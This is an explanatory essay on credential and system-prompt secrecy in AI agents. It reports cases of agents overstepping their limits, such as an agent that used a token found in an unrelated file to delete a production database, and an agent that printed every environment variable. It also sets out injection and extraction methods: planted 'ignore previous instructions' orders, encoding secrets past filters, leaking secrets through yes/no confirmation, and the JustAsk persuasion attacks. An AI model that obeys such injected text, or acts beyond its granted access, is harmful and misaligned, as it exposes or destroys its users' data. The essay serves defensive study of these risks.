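# Can a language model be trusted to hold credentials it must not reveal?

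## What does it mean for a language model to hold a secret?

A large language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives. Developers wrap it in a second program that carries out actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command, searching a mailbox or calling a web service. The two together form an *agent*. Many services require proof of identity, so agents use *credentials*, strings such as passwords, API keys and access tokens that grant access to whoever presents them. Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, who can use it to steer the agent into revealing or misusing its credentials.

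Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and work on the user's account at GitHub, a service where programmers keep their projects in folders called repositories. A customer named Anna emails to report a bug, and the user tells the assistant to file her report in the right repository. To do so, the assistant's program has to present an access token to GitHub. The user wants the bug filed without anyone else getting the token.

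### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an assistant works. The program keeps a list of messages, each marked with the role of whoever produced it. The first message is the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, which users usually do not see. The user's request comes next. The program turns the list into one long text, adds descriptions of the available tools, and passes all of it to the model. This text is the *context*, which is everything the model receives when it produces its next output.

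The model then produces either an answer for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request such as "search the mailbox for messages from Anna". The program runs the search, appends Anna's email to the list, and sends the whole list to the model again. Suppose the model's next output is a tool call to create a bug report on GitHub. The program makes that request with the token attached, appends GitHub's reply, and sends the list back to the model, repeating this process until the model produces an answer instead of a tool call. Only the surrounding program can execute tool calls, and a developer can write it to refuse them.

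An agent's context grows as it works. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, that each request to the model repeats the previous one in full and adds the new material at the end. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single task from the user. A credential that slips into the context early therefore goes to the model again with every later request, at least until the program condenses the history to save room.

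Suppose now that the email comes from someone posing as Anna, and that below the bug report it tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the user's newest message to an outside address. If the model obeys, the email has worked as a *prompt injection*, which is text in the data an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Developers fixed SQL injection because a database engine can process a command separately from the data it applies to. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training can make a model much more likely to ignore planted instructions, but it does not separate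 instructions from data, and David C thinks it quite possible that nothing ever will.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that once a stranger's text is in the context, designers should assume the stranger controls everything that follows, including tool calls. This surely overestimates how often attacks work, but a design based on it doesn't depend on how good the current model is.

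### Where the token is

"The assistant has my GitHub token" can describe three quite different arrangements.

If a user pastes the token into the chat or a developer writes it into the system prompt, its characters are in the context, and the model can output them as easily as any other words. Text in the context is also hard to confine. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces a pasted key into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Engineers built most of these to retain text and make it easy to find.

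The token may instead be in a file or an environment variable (a named setting that a program receives when it starts) that the agent's tools can read. Coding agents commonly work this way. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that they pick up whatever credentials are already on the developer's machine. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, reports that every process a tool starts and every helper agent inherits the credentials, with no isolation.

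A model's context may contain no trace of a token the model can reach, but one command that prints the environment is enough to put it there. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from a routine code review in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, read out all the environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords. Agent frameworks also feed the model whatever a tool prints, so a leftover debugging line that prints a key puts the key in the context, as *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) observes.

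In the remaining arrangement, the model's context contains only a name for the token, such as "github-work". A separate program, called a credential broker, stores the token itself and adds it to outgoing requests. As long as the agent cannot read the broker's storage and no service echoes the token back, the token never enters the context, so the model cannot reveal it.

Strictly speaking, a language model holds a secret only when the secret is in its context. Most people who say that an agent "has" their password probably mean that the agent can access the password, which can then enter the context at any step of the agent's loop.

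### Revealing and misusing

If the assistant has only a name for the token, it can never print the token itself. The false Anna can still write that the repository "payroll" is obsolete and should be deleted. If the assistant requests the deletion, the broker attaches the token and GitHub deletes the repository, even though the token has remained secret. Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a broker, concede that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an operation that is authorized and destructive.

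Misuse of a credential can cause damage without an attacker or disclosure. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's production database. The cloud provider wiped the backups in the same call, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

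*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports the opposite failure at Together AI, which runs models for other companies. Together AI's coding agent committed a credential to a public repository, and an intruder used it to download samples of customers' prompts. The agent did nothing else harmful with the credential.

Misusing one secret can also reveal another. Ganesan recounts a 2025 incident similar to the email assistant case. Someone posted a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository. An agent that read it opened the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). The agent did not need to print its token, which gave it access to every repository the user could reach.

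Security researchers had a name for this long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff gave the compiler, the program that translates users' code, permission to write to a system directory so it could keep a file of usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, it overwrote the billing records.

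Hardy traces the problem to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler acted partly for the company and partly for the user, and it had no way to state which of them it was opening a given file for. He does not blame the compiler's code, which was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the program gained the extra permission. His remedy is the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A user who wants debugging output must hand over a capability for the file that will receive it, and the user has no capability for the billing records.

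The email assistant is a deputy of the same kind, using the user's authority on a target chosen by the false Anna. Its confusion is harder to fix than that of Hardy's compiler. The compiler got the name of the statistics file from its own code and the name of the debugging file from the user, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. The email assistant has the user's request and the false Anna's email in the same context, and the model's tool call doesn't record which one prompted it. For this reason, David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises limiting what it can do rather than trying to cure its confusion.

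Hiding the token better does not prevent confused deputy attacks. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from these attacks and relates it to integrity. An agent with a credential needs both integrity, which in information-flow theory concerns who may influence a piece of data, and secrecy, which concerns who may read it.

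### Who might learn it

Whether a token is secret depends on who might see it. In the example, the token belongs to the user, who is allowed to see it. But if a company offers the assistant to its customers and puts its own token in the system prompt, each customer is a possible attacker who can keep trying new questions.

An attacker who can only write a document is in a weaker position. The false Anna cannot see the conversation, so she has to get the agent to send her the token in a reply or post it in a public bug report. Costa and colleagues base their threat model on this kind of attacker. The attacker can tamper with the data that tools fetch and see the effects of certain tool calls, but cannot see what passes between the program and the model.

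Other people can see an agent's tool calls without sending it any messages. Whoever runs a web server sees every address the agent requests from it, including any text the agent put in the address. Company staff who read logs are observers too. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven channels through which data can escape: final answers, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs and saved files. Someone who checks only the final answers misses the other six. Ganesan adds another observer, a malicious program on the same computer, which can read any token it can access without going through the model.

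The company running the model also receives every context in full, so it already has any credential in the context before an attack begins. Bolin notes that OpenAI customers can opt into Zero Data Retention, under which the company does not store their data, though its servers still have to process it. Costa and colleagues do not include the company as an observer in their model. That seems reasonable for someone who already trusts the supplier with their email, but less so for someone whose contract forbids sharing the credential with anyone.

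### What counts as a leak

For example, a GitHub token in the format introduced in 2021 has a short prefix such as "ghp_", then 30 random characters drawn from 62 letters and digits, then a six-character checksum that lets software recognise a genuine token.

The simplest way for a model to leak a token is to copy it verbatim. This is also the easiest leak to catch, because GitHub added the prefix to its tokens so that scanners could find stray ones. A model can get past such a scanner by encoding the token, for example by writing it backwards or putting a space after every character, and the recipient then undoes the change.

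A token can also leak in pieces, and someone who collects enough of them can work out the rest. The random part is 30 characters long and has about 178 bits of entropy, or roughly 2^178 possible values. Someone who has 20 of those characters still faces 62^10 possibilities, or about 8 × 10^17. If they also have the 32-bit checksum, a home computer can discard every candidate that does not match it. Only about one in four billion will match, which leaves some 200 million candidates. With 23 characters and the checksum, about 800 remain, few enough to try on GitHub itself.

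The last form is confirmation, in which the model answers yes-or-no questions about the secret. Asking whether the token is a particular string is useless to an attacker because there are 2^178 possibilities. But asking whether its first character is in the first half of the 62-character alphabet reveals one bit. Six truthful answers are enough to identify a character, and 180 are enough to identify all thirty, though no answer contains any part of the token. An agent can also answer without words, by fetching one web page for yes and another for no, which gives the owner of the pages the same information. Noninterference is a strict standard under which changing a secret must not change anything an unauthorised observer can see, so even one such answer violates it.

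The secrets discussed so far are random strings, but much of what companies want to hide in a context is the instructions in the system prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a widely used list of security risks, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose instructions set a transfer limit of $5,000 a day. A paraphrase of that instruction is as useful to an attacker as the exact wording. He may not even need a paraphrase, since he can work out many of a chatbot's rules by using it and watching what it refuses. A paraphrase of a token ("a long string that starts with ghp") is useless to him, but one exact copy gives him everything the token protects. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, an internet standard, call this kind of token a bearer token, meaning that any party in possession of it can use it.

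The user's emails are like the instructions in this respect, because revealing the gist of a diagnosis reveals the diagnosis. A leak of the emails is also harder to repair. An owner who notices that a token was stolen can revoke it and get a new one, but can't do the same with a medical record or a business plan.

OWASP advises developers to keep credentials out of the system prompt and not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control. The 2026 edition of its top 10 list, as described in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, no longer has an entry named after the system prompt, but it has one called "hidden context exposure".

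Keys and instructions also need different tests. To test whether a model leaked a key, an experimenter can plant a random string and search the output for it and its likely encodings. For instructions or private facts, someone has to decide how close a paraphrase must be to count as a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues use planted strings where they can, and a second language model as the judge elsewhere.

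## How do credentials leak from agents in practice?

The credential leaks that became known in 2026 had four main causes: ordinary software faults, mistakes by agents, attacks, and failures at model providers. Better model behaviour could have prevented the agents' mistakes and many of the attacks, but it would have made little difference to the software faults and none to the provider failures.

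### The life of a pasted key

Kenney and colleagues describe credential exposure as a chain of five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. In the introduction stage, the user of the email assistant might paste the access token into the chat because the assistant can't connect to GitHub. Developers also introduce credentials when they write a key into a prompt template, a notebook or a tool's configuration.

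Propagation, the spread of the token into the conversation history, logs and other stores, begins before the assistant sends any request to GitHub. If the assistant writes a script to file Anna's bug, it may copy the token into the script, and if the script crashes, the error report may include the line containing the token. Deleting the chat message doesn't remove these other copies.

The trigger is whatever causes one of these copies to leak. It could be an injected instruction like the one in the false Anna's email, a malicious reply from a tool, a question that gets the model to recite its system prompt, or an ordinary mistake by the model. Researchers have studied this stage more than any other.

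At the execution stage, somebody uses the token, and the damage depends on what it permits. A token that can only read one repository exposes that repository, while a broad one lets its holder delete projects or publish private code. At the last stage, persistence, a thief can keep using the token from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the user has closed the chat and uninstalled the assistant.

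Kenney and colleagues argue that designers can eliminate introduction and propagation by keeping the key out of everything the agent can see, and they tested a vault that does this. Execution and persistence need other remedies, such as narrowing permissions and replacing keys regularly.

Agents also work among many keys that had already leaked. Kenney and colleagues report that GitGuardian, which sells secret scanners, counted 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before. They caution that the count does not show how many of the secrets still worked.

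### Faults in the software around the model

The best measurements of how agent software handles credentials come from Chen and colleagues' study of agent skills. A skill is a folder that equips an agent for a particular task, with instructions in ordinary language and usually some scripts for the agent to run. People share skills on public marketplaces, and in many agent frameworks a skill runs on the user's computer with all the user's permissions.

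Chen and colleagues copied the listings of one large marketplace, SkillsMP, on 12 February 2026 and randomly sampled 17,022 of its 170,226 skills. They first ran a keyword search for the prefixes of known keys, words such as "token", and code that reads environment variables. This ruled out 8,343 skills.

They then filtered the remaining skills by how they used these words. In the written instructions, they kept a match if a verb such as "send" or "log" appeared within a few sentences of it, or if the passage resembled a prompt injection or an attempt to trick the user into handing over a key. In the scripts, they kept a match if the code passed the credential directly to a function that sends data over the network or writes to a log or file. That left 3,156 skills.

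The researchers ran each of these skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment, under Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. They supplied fake credentials with a marker unique to each skill, so that they could recognise any that leaked. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text planted in something it read, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key. They flagged a skill if it showed signs of a leak in at least two of the ordinary runs or any of the hostile ones.

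The initial screening flagged 1,427 skills, but many had a legitimate reason to send credentials. A weather skill, for example, has to send its key to the weather service. Three authors compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation and cleared 907. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 issues, which the authors sorted into ten patterns. They judged that the issues came from carelessness in 437 of these skills and from malice in 83.

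| Skills | Pattern | Typical case | Issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless | Information exposure | A debugging line prints a token | 1,007 |
| Careless | Hard-coded credentials | The source code contains a working key | 249 |
| Careless | Insecure storage | A password sits in a command that other programs can read | 110 |
| Careless | Artifact leakage | A private key stays behind in a temporary file | 5 |
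| Malicious | Remote exploitation | A hidden command gives an attacker control of the computer | 176 |
| Malicious | Defense evasion | Encoding disguises harmful code from scanners | 116 |
| Malicious | Credential compromise | A script steals login keys or environment variables | 28 |
| Malicious | Data exfiltration | A script records keystrokes or sends data to an outside address | 12 |
| Malicious | Resource hijacking | A script mines cryptocurrency | 4 |
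| Malicious | Persistence | A script keeps contacting the attacker's server | 1 |

Debugging output accounts for 73.5% of the issues in careless skills, or 59% of all 1,708 issues. Programmers print values to check their code and sometimes forget to remove the lines. In an ordinary program, the output appears on the programmer's screen and does little harm, but agent frameworks put it in the model's context because scripts report their results by printing them.

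One skill for Google's office software, for example, printed both the access token and the refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens. Once the tokens were in the context, a request such as "show me the tokens in the output" could extract them. Chen and colleagues confirmed in the sandbox that an injected instruction could also extract them.

These figures count faults, which may not have led to any theft. Chen and colleagues treat a credential as leaked once it reaches any recipient or channel that the skill's task does not require, so a token printed into the context counts even if no outsider ever sees it. A skill with ten careless lines can also count ten times, but this makes little difference to the overall result because 352 of the 437 careless skills had the problem.

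A better-behaved model could do little about this except refuse to repeat the token to someone who asks. By the time the model receives the printed token, it is already in the context, and probably in the logs and on the provider's servers. Chen and colleagues want frameworks to remove anything that looks like a credential from printed output before the model receives it. That should work well against accidents, since a forgotten debugging line prints the key undisguised, but it would miss a password with no recognisable format.

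Models may help more when they write code. About 72% of the cases with hard-coded credentials came from projects whose change history mentioned an AI coding tool. Chen and colleagues suggest that these tools spread the practice, but the figure is weak evidence because they do not say how many projects without hard-coded credentials also used such tools. Still, an assistant that declined to write a key into source code would have prevented at least some of these leaks.

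Hard-coded keys are also difficult to remove once a project has been copied. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases after the researchers reported them, but the same keys remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a project that do not pick up later deletions. Revoking the keys would have made every copy of them useless.

### Mistakes by the agent

An agent can expose a credential even when the software works correctly. Udinmwen reported a code review in which a coding assistant leaked live passwords. Nobody was attacking the assistant, and it had permission to run the command it used, but it read far more than it needed. It could have asked where its missing configuration file was, or read only the variable it was looking for.

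According to Together AI, a coding agent at the company published a credential in a public repository. An automatic check for known key formats before each upload might well have caught it, and many software teams already run one.

*AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that agents have also exposed companies' sensitive data in screenshots, a problem called "PixelLeak". A scanner that searches only text will miss a key in a screenshot.

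Better model behaviour would have helped most in cases like the code review and the Together AI incident, where the agent had a safe way to do the job but chose an unsafe one. Two incidents are too few to show how often this happens. The sandbox runs don't show it either, because Chen and colleagues used them to look for faults in the skills, not mistakes by Claude Code.

Any customer who had pasted a key into one of the prompts that the intruder downloaded in the Together AI leak may also have lost that key, through a mistake by somebody else's agent. *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026), lists Together among the providers that later published security notices. Together's notice concerned a leak of prompts in June and July 2026, presumably the same incident.

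### Attacks

An attacker can steal credentials by writing a malicious skill or by writing something that a skill will read. Chen and colleagues found 83 malicious skills. One offered to fetch weather forecasts, but its script also read the user's credential file and sent the contents to the attacker. Another, supposedly for trading cryptocurrency, contained an encoded command that downloaded a program from the attacker's server. The program showed a fake macOS password window and monitored the clipboard for keys. One malicious payload appeared in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

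In these cases, credentials can leak when the model runs a script whose description looks harmless, even if the model itself reveals nothing. A more careful model might read the script first and notice, for example, that a weather forecasting script reads the user's passwords without needing them. Chen and colleagues could identify 76.3% of all the affected skills only by considering the written instructions and the code together. Conventional scanners are poor at that, but a language model could probably do it quite well. Encoded commands would be harder to check, though a command that decodes and runs hidden code is suspicious in itself.

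The hostile runs in the sandbox tested the other kind of attack by including planted text. In these runs, 237 careless skills leaked at least once, though each had leaked in no more than one of its three ordinary runs. The planted text was sometimes as crude as an order to ignore previous instructions and output the API key. A model that ignored it would have protected most of these credentials. All the runs used Claude Code with its default settings, so a different agent might have done better or worse.

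These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution. By the paper's own classification, only 283 skills (200 careless and all 83 malicious ones) leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs.

Model behaviour was often only part of the problem. Of the 437 careless skills, 352 had the information-exposure fault and 237 leaked mainly under attack, so at least 152 fell into both groups. For many of those, deleting a line of code might have stopped the attack, however easy the model was to trick.

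### Failures at the provider

A prompt often passes through several companies on its way to the model, and a thief at any of them can copy a credential without asking the model for anything. To find where this happens, HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, and his team planted secrets in about two million prompts. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), he reports that they found three providers with intruders in their systems.

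The planted secrets were canaries, bait that sets off an alarm when someone uses it. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, they included unique web addresses and access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys were real, but the accounts behind them were empty and recorded every attempt to log in. Each secret appeared in only one request, so if someone tried a key, Moore's team could look up the prompt that had contained it, the model and route they had chosen, and the privacy setting they had requested.

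That identifies the request but not necessarily the company at fault, because several companies may have handled it. So Moore's team also mapped the routes. They included the URL of an image on a Dragos server in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of the fetch. They also sent slightly malformed requests. Each company wrapped the next one's error message in its own, so the team could use the layers to work out the order in which the companies had handled the request. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred passed through a system they could not identify.

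The earliest theft was in mid-July 2026, and none of the three providers knew of a breach until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the intruder took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Moore's team had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The intruder copied every request from those periods, including some that the provider rejected before any model ran, so a model can't have leaked the keys in those requests. Moore infers that the intruder was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems, but the provider has not confirmed this.

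These thefts also skipped a stage of Kenney and colleagues' chain, going straight from propagation to execution with no injected instruction or careless answer in between. The thieves tried some of the keys within hours. They searched the accounts for stored files and more secrets, attempted to switch on paid AI models, and tried to create their own users so they could get back in later. One attacker had apparently broken into two of the providers, since keys from both turned up on the same rented server.

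In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests used the Zero Data Retention setting. This could not have helped much, because the setting controls what the provider stores, and an intruder can copy a prompt while the provider is still processing it.

Other credentials leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace where people resell access to models, some sellers offered the lowest price and recorded the prompts they received. Someone on a home internet connection in France took passwords from two of those prompts and typed them by hand to try to log in to a server.

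Moore's team also found that a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos has not named, had opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts that asked for no retention or no data collection. An opened link might only mean that a program followed it while handling the prompt. But 24 days after one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

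Three breached providers is a minimum, because a theft is detected only when the thief uses the canary. But in the largest breach, thieves took a couple of hundred keys from about two million prompts, so they probably copied only a small share of all requests. An agent is more exposed than these single requests because it resends its whole context at every step. If a user pastes a key in the morning and the agent is still working in the afternoon, a thief who copies the provider's traffic for a few minutes that afternoon will get the key.

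OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers, responded within days. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models. Some of the withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method for continual testing. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had not named the three providers as of 1 December. KBY Technologies notes that neither company has said whether they are the three that Dragos found.

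That leaves customers with little information for choosing a provider. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, advises them to replace any key that may have been in a prompt and to block new ones on the user's computer before they are sent. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells a tool for this purpose, but the advice fits what Moore's team found.

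## Can a model keep its instructions secret when someone tries to extract them?

Even if the software has no faults and the provider is honest, an attacker can ask the model to reveal its context. Researchers call this *prompt extraction*, because the usual target is the system prompt. The obvious defence is to instruct the model not to reveal it.

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted supposedly secret system messages from Claude and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and concluded that "prompts are not secrets". They also tested a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt, but attackers could get around it.

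### A contest over six characters

Most of this research concerns instructions, but in a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine learning security, the secret was a random string, which is much closer to a password. The organisers, Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024). They put six random letters and digits into the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Meta's Llama-2 70B. Teams wrote defences and then attacked each other's.

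A defence could consist of extra text in the system prompt, a Python program that edited the model's answers, and another language model call that edited them again. A defence that refused every request would have been unbeatable, so the organisers also tested each defence on ordinary questions. They accepted 44 of 72 submissions.

Attackers could first practise on every defence without limit, against secrets that changed. In the scored phase, each defence had one fixed secret, and a team had ten guesses at it. The score started at 1,050 points and fell by 50 for every chat the team used. Each successful team also reduced the value of that defence by 15% for everyone. There were 62^6, or about 57 billion, possible strings, so ten blind guesses had almost no chance of finding the secret.

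Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, and 35 of the 65 attacking teams extracted at least one secret. Of the 137,063 chats, 5,461 (4%) led to a correct guess.

The 4% success rate per chat makes the defences look better than they were, because attackers rarely stop after one chat. The records contain 1,186 pairings of an attacking team and a defence, and the team got the secret in 610 of them (51%). Each pairing had 116 chats on average. If every chat had an independent 4% chance of success, almost all the pairings would have ended in a leak, so some defences must have been much harder to break than others, or some teams much worse at breaking them.

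The three winning defences all put fake secrets in the prompt as decoys and used a program to filter the real one out of the model's answers. Attackers recognised the decoys because the same strings kept coming back, and told the model to ignore them. They got past the filters by having the model write the secret in a form the filter's author had not foreseen. Some set a task, such as repairing code, that the model tended to complete by filling in the secret without being asked for it.

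Longer chats also succeeded more often. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of successful chats but only 6% of unsuccessful ones. Some teams started with harmless questions because they found the model then cooperated more readily.

The filters gave some attackers a way to check their guesses. A defence could respond differently when the model's answer contained the real secret, so a team could test a possible secret without using up one of its ten guesses.

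In the contest, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 could not reliably keep a short random string secret from people who could talk to them at length. Both models are now several generations old. The attackers also had much more freedom than a stranger who can only write to an agent, as in the public email challenge in the next section.

### An agent that asks the questions

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated extraction attacks. The work began when they asked Claude Code for its system prompt, saying that they wanted to compare it with those of its helper agents. Claude Code showed them the prompt immediately. The helpers refused at first, but Claude Code obtained their prompts after the researchers told it to use extraction strategies.

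They turned this into a program called JustAsk, in which a coding agent questions another model. It has 28 hand-designed methods, 14 of which need only one message. Some of these 14 change the form of the request, such as by using another language, an encoding or a role-play. They work when a model has learned to refuse plain requests but not disguised ones. Others use persuasion, such as a claim of authority, an urgent deadline, flattery, or an invitation to reflect on what guides the model's behaviour. Persuasive methods exploit the conflict between training a model to help and training it to keep things confidential.

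The remaining fourteen methods spread the request over several messages. In one, the attacker starts with a small question that any model would answer and asks for a little more each time. In another, the attacker begins with unrelated tasks and changes the subject later.

JustAsk has 20 attempts for each target. Before each attempt it calculates a score for every method and picks the highest:

score = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

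Here r is the method's success rate so far on this target, N is the total number of attempts, and n is the number made with this method. The second term is large for methods that JustAsk has rarely tried, which keeps the program from settling too early on one that happened to work. This is a standard rule for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. With 28 methods and only 20 attempts, the second term probably matters more than the success rates. Zheng and colleagues make clear that only the program's choice of methods adapts, though they call it "self-evolving".

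JustAsk reportedly extracted the instructions of all 41 models tested through OpenRouter, after 2.8 turns on average. The 12 closed models averaged 4.8 turns, the 23 with downloadable weights 2.4, and the six versions retrained by hobbyists and small companies 1.3. Inviting the model to reflect once was enough for 33 of the 41. OpenAI's models resisted most, and one extraction from GPT-5.2-Codex took 11 turns.

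### What the 100% counts

The researchers did not know the true prompts of most of these models, so they checked whether the extracted texts agreed with each other.

Zheng and colleagues compared answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (3,072 in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, a · b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They measured the similarity between two answers obtained with the same method and between answers obtained with different methods, then averaged the two to get a consistency score. They counted a score of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction.

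They chose that threshold after examining the scores of their own attempts, and the number of successes depends heavily on it. At 0.75, 37 of the 41 models would have counted as successes, compared with 30 at 0.80 and 19 at 0.85.

The record of the scores is also confusing. According to a note to the full results, the researchers recorded the same-method score for two models and the different-method score for 32, yet the results list both scores for all 41. The log for MiniMax M2.1 describes a single attempt that needed "no additional validation", although consistency can't be measured from a single answer.

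A more basic problem, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that consistency measures agreement, not accuracy. In their worked example, two methods produce answers with a similarity of 0.891. Both answers say that the model is an assistant made by a certain company, that it tries to be helpful and honest, and that it declines harmful requests. Nearly any commercial assistant would describe itself this way without a system prompt, because its developer trained it to behave like that, so the agreement is weak evidence that the answers are accurate.

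Zheng and colleagues sorted the extractions by quality. Most of them, from 28 models (68%), contained only a basic identity and generic principles. Another 29% had detailed structure and specific rules. One extraction (2%), from xAI's Grok, was verbatim.

Many of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues targeted may have had no hidden prompt to extract. A company that runs a chat app normally writes a system prompt for it, but the researchers reached all 41 models through an API, where the caller usually supplies the system prompt and can leave it out. Some hosts may add text of their own, and some downloadable models come with a default prompt, but the researchers do not show that anyone had put hidden instructions in each context.

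Several of the logs fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a verbatim document. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named three different developers depending on the method. Eleven of the 41 models named a wrong developer at least once. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained other models' output, and they are probably right. If a model's account of who made it came from training, its account of its principles may have too.

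Running JustAsk on a model whose system prompt is known to be empty would be a simple and very useful control. If the answers still scored above 0.7, a score that high would be weak evidence that anyone had extracted a prompt. Zheng and colleagues report no such run.

Another problem with measuring similarity of meaning is that a working chatbot has to reveal some of its instructions. *PromptKeeper* (2024), which proposes a defence against extraction, treats ordinary questions such as "How can you help me?" as a possible route for leaks, since system prompts usually describe the model's role. When a tax company's chatbot answers "I can help with your tax return", it reveals part of its prompt, as its owner would want.

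### Prompts that can be checked

The evidence is better where the true prompt is known. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the text that JustAsk extracted had a similarity of 0.89 to the published version. The extracted text included the prompt's markup and details about xAI's products. For one of Claude Code's helper agents, the similarity was 0.94, measured against a prompt that other people had recovered from the program's files.

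Zheng and colleagues also tested JustAsk on two coding agents whose source code is public. It scored 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI. The researchers also report scores of 0.62 to 0.68 for three closed products (Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot CLI), but do not explain where they got the true prompts for these products.

So models reveal real hidden instructions, sometimes in great detail. The five Claude Code prompts total roughly 5,000 words. But these prompts were not well guarded. Those of Grok, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are online, and anyone who installs Claude Code can unpack its files. Their developers had little reason to train the models to hide them, and Zheng and colleagues regard Grok's openness as a design choice.

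Accurate extractions were also harder to get than consistent ones. Codex CLI would have missed the 0.7 threshold had it applied to accuracy, and JustAsk averaged only 0.703 over the five products, with 15 attempts at each.

In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, clever questioning eventually recovered only a little more than a plain request. An agent that made a plain request scored about 0.80, however many attempts it had. JustAsk, which used cleverer questions, scored lower than that with three attempts (0.756), but reached 0.867 with five and 0.889 with ten.

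### Telling the model not to reveal it

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether instructions can protect a prompt. They wrote a prompt for each of four models and attacked three versions of it. The first had no protection. The second ended with a sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The third ended with about 2,500 characters of instructions that listed the types of attack and supplied a standard refusal. The figures show how similar the extracted text was to the true prompt, so a lower figure means better protection.

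| Model | No defence | "Do not reveal" | Attack-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The single sentence lowered the average score by 6%, though Claude's score rose slightly. The longer instructions lowered the average by 18.4%. Every score stayed above 0.5, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers can still extract substantial information whatever instructions the prompt contains.

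This is hard to judge because each prompt contained a model's identity and guidelines as JustAsk had extracted them in the earlier experiment. A model that ignored its prompt and described itself from training might therefore have scored quite well. To interpret the scores, we would need to know what each model scores without being given the prompt. The longer instructions would have stopped most of the leak if that score were 0.55, but little of it if the score were 0.1.

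Zheng and colleagues also call the 18.4% reduction a practical upper bound on what instructions can do when the defender has only API access. Testing one set of instructions on four models can't establish that, because someone else may write better instructions.

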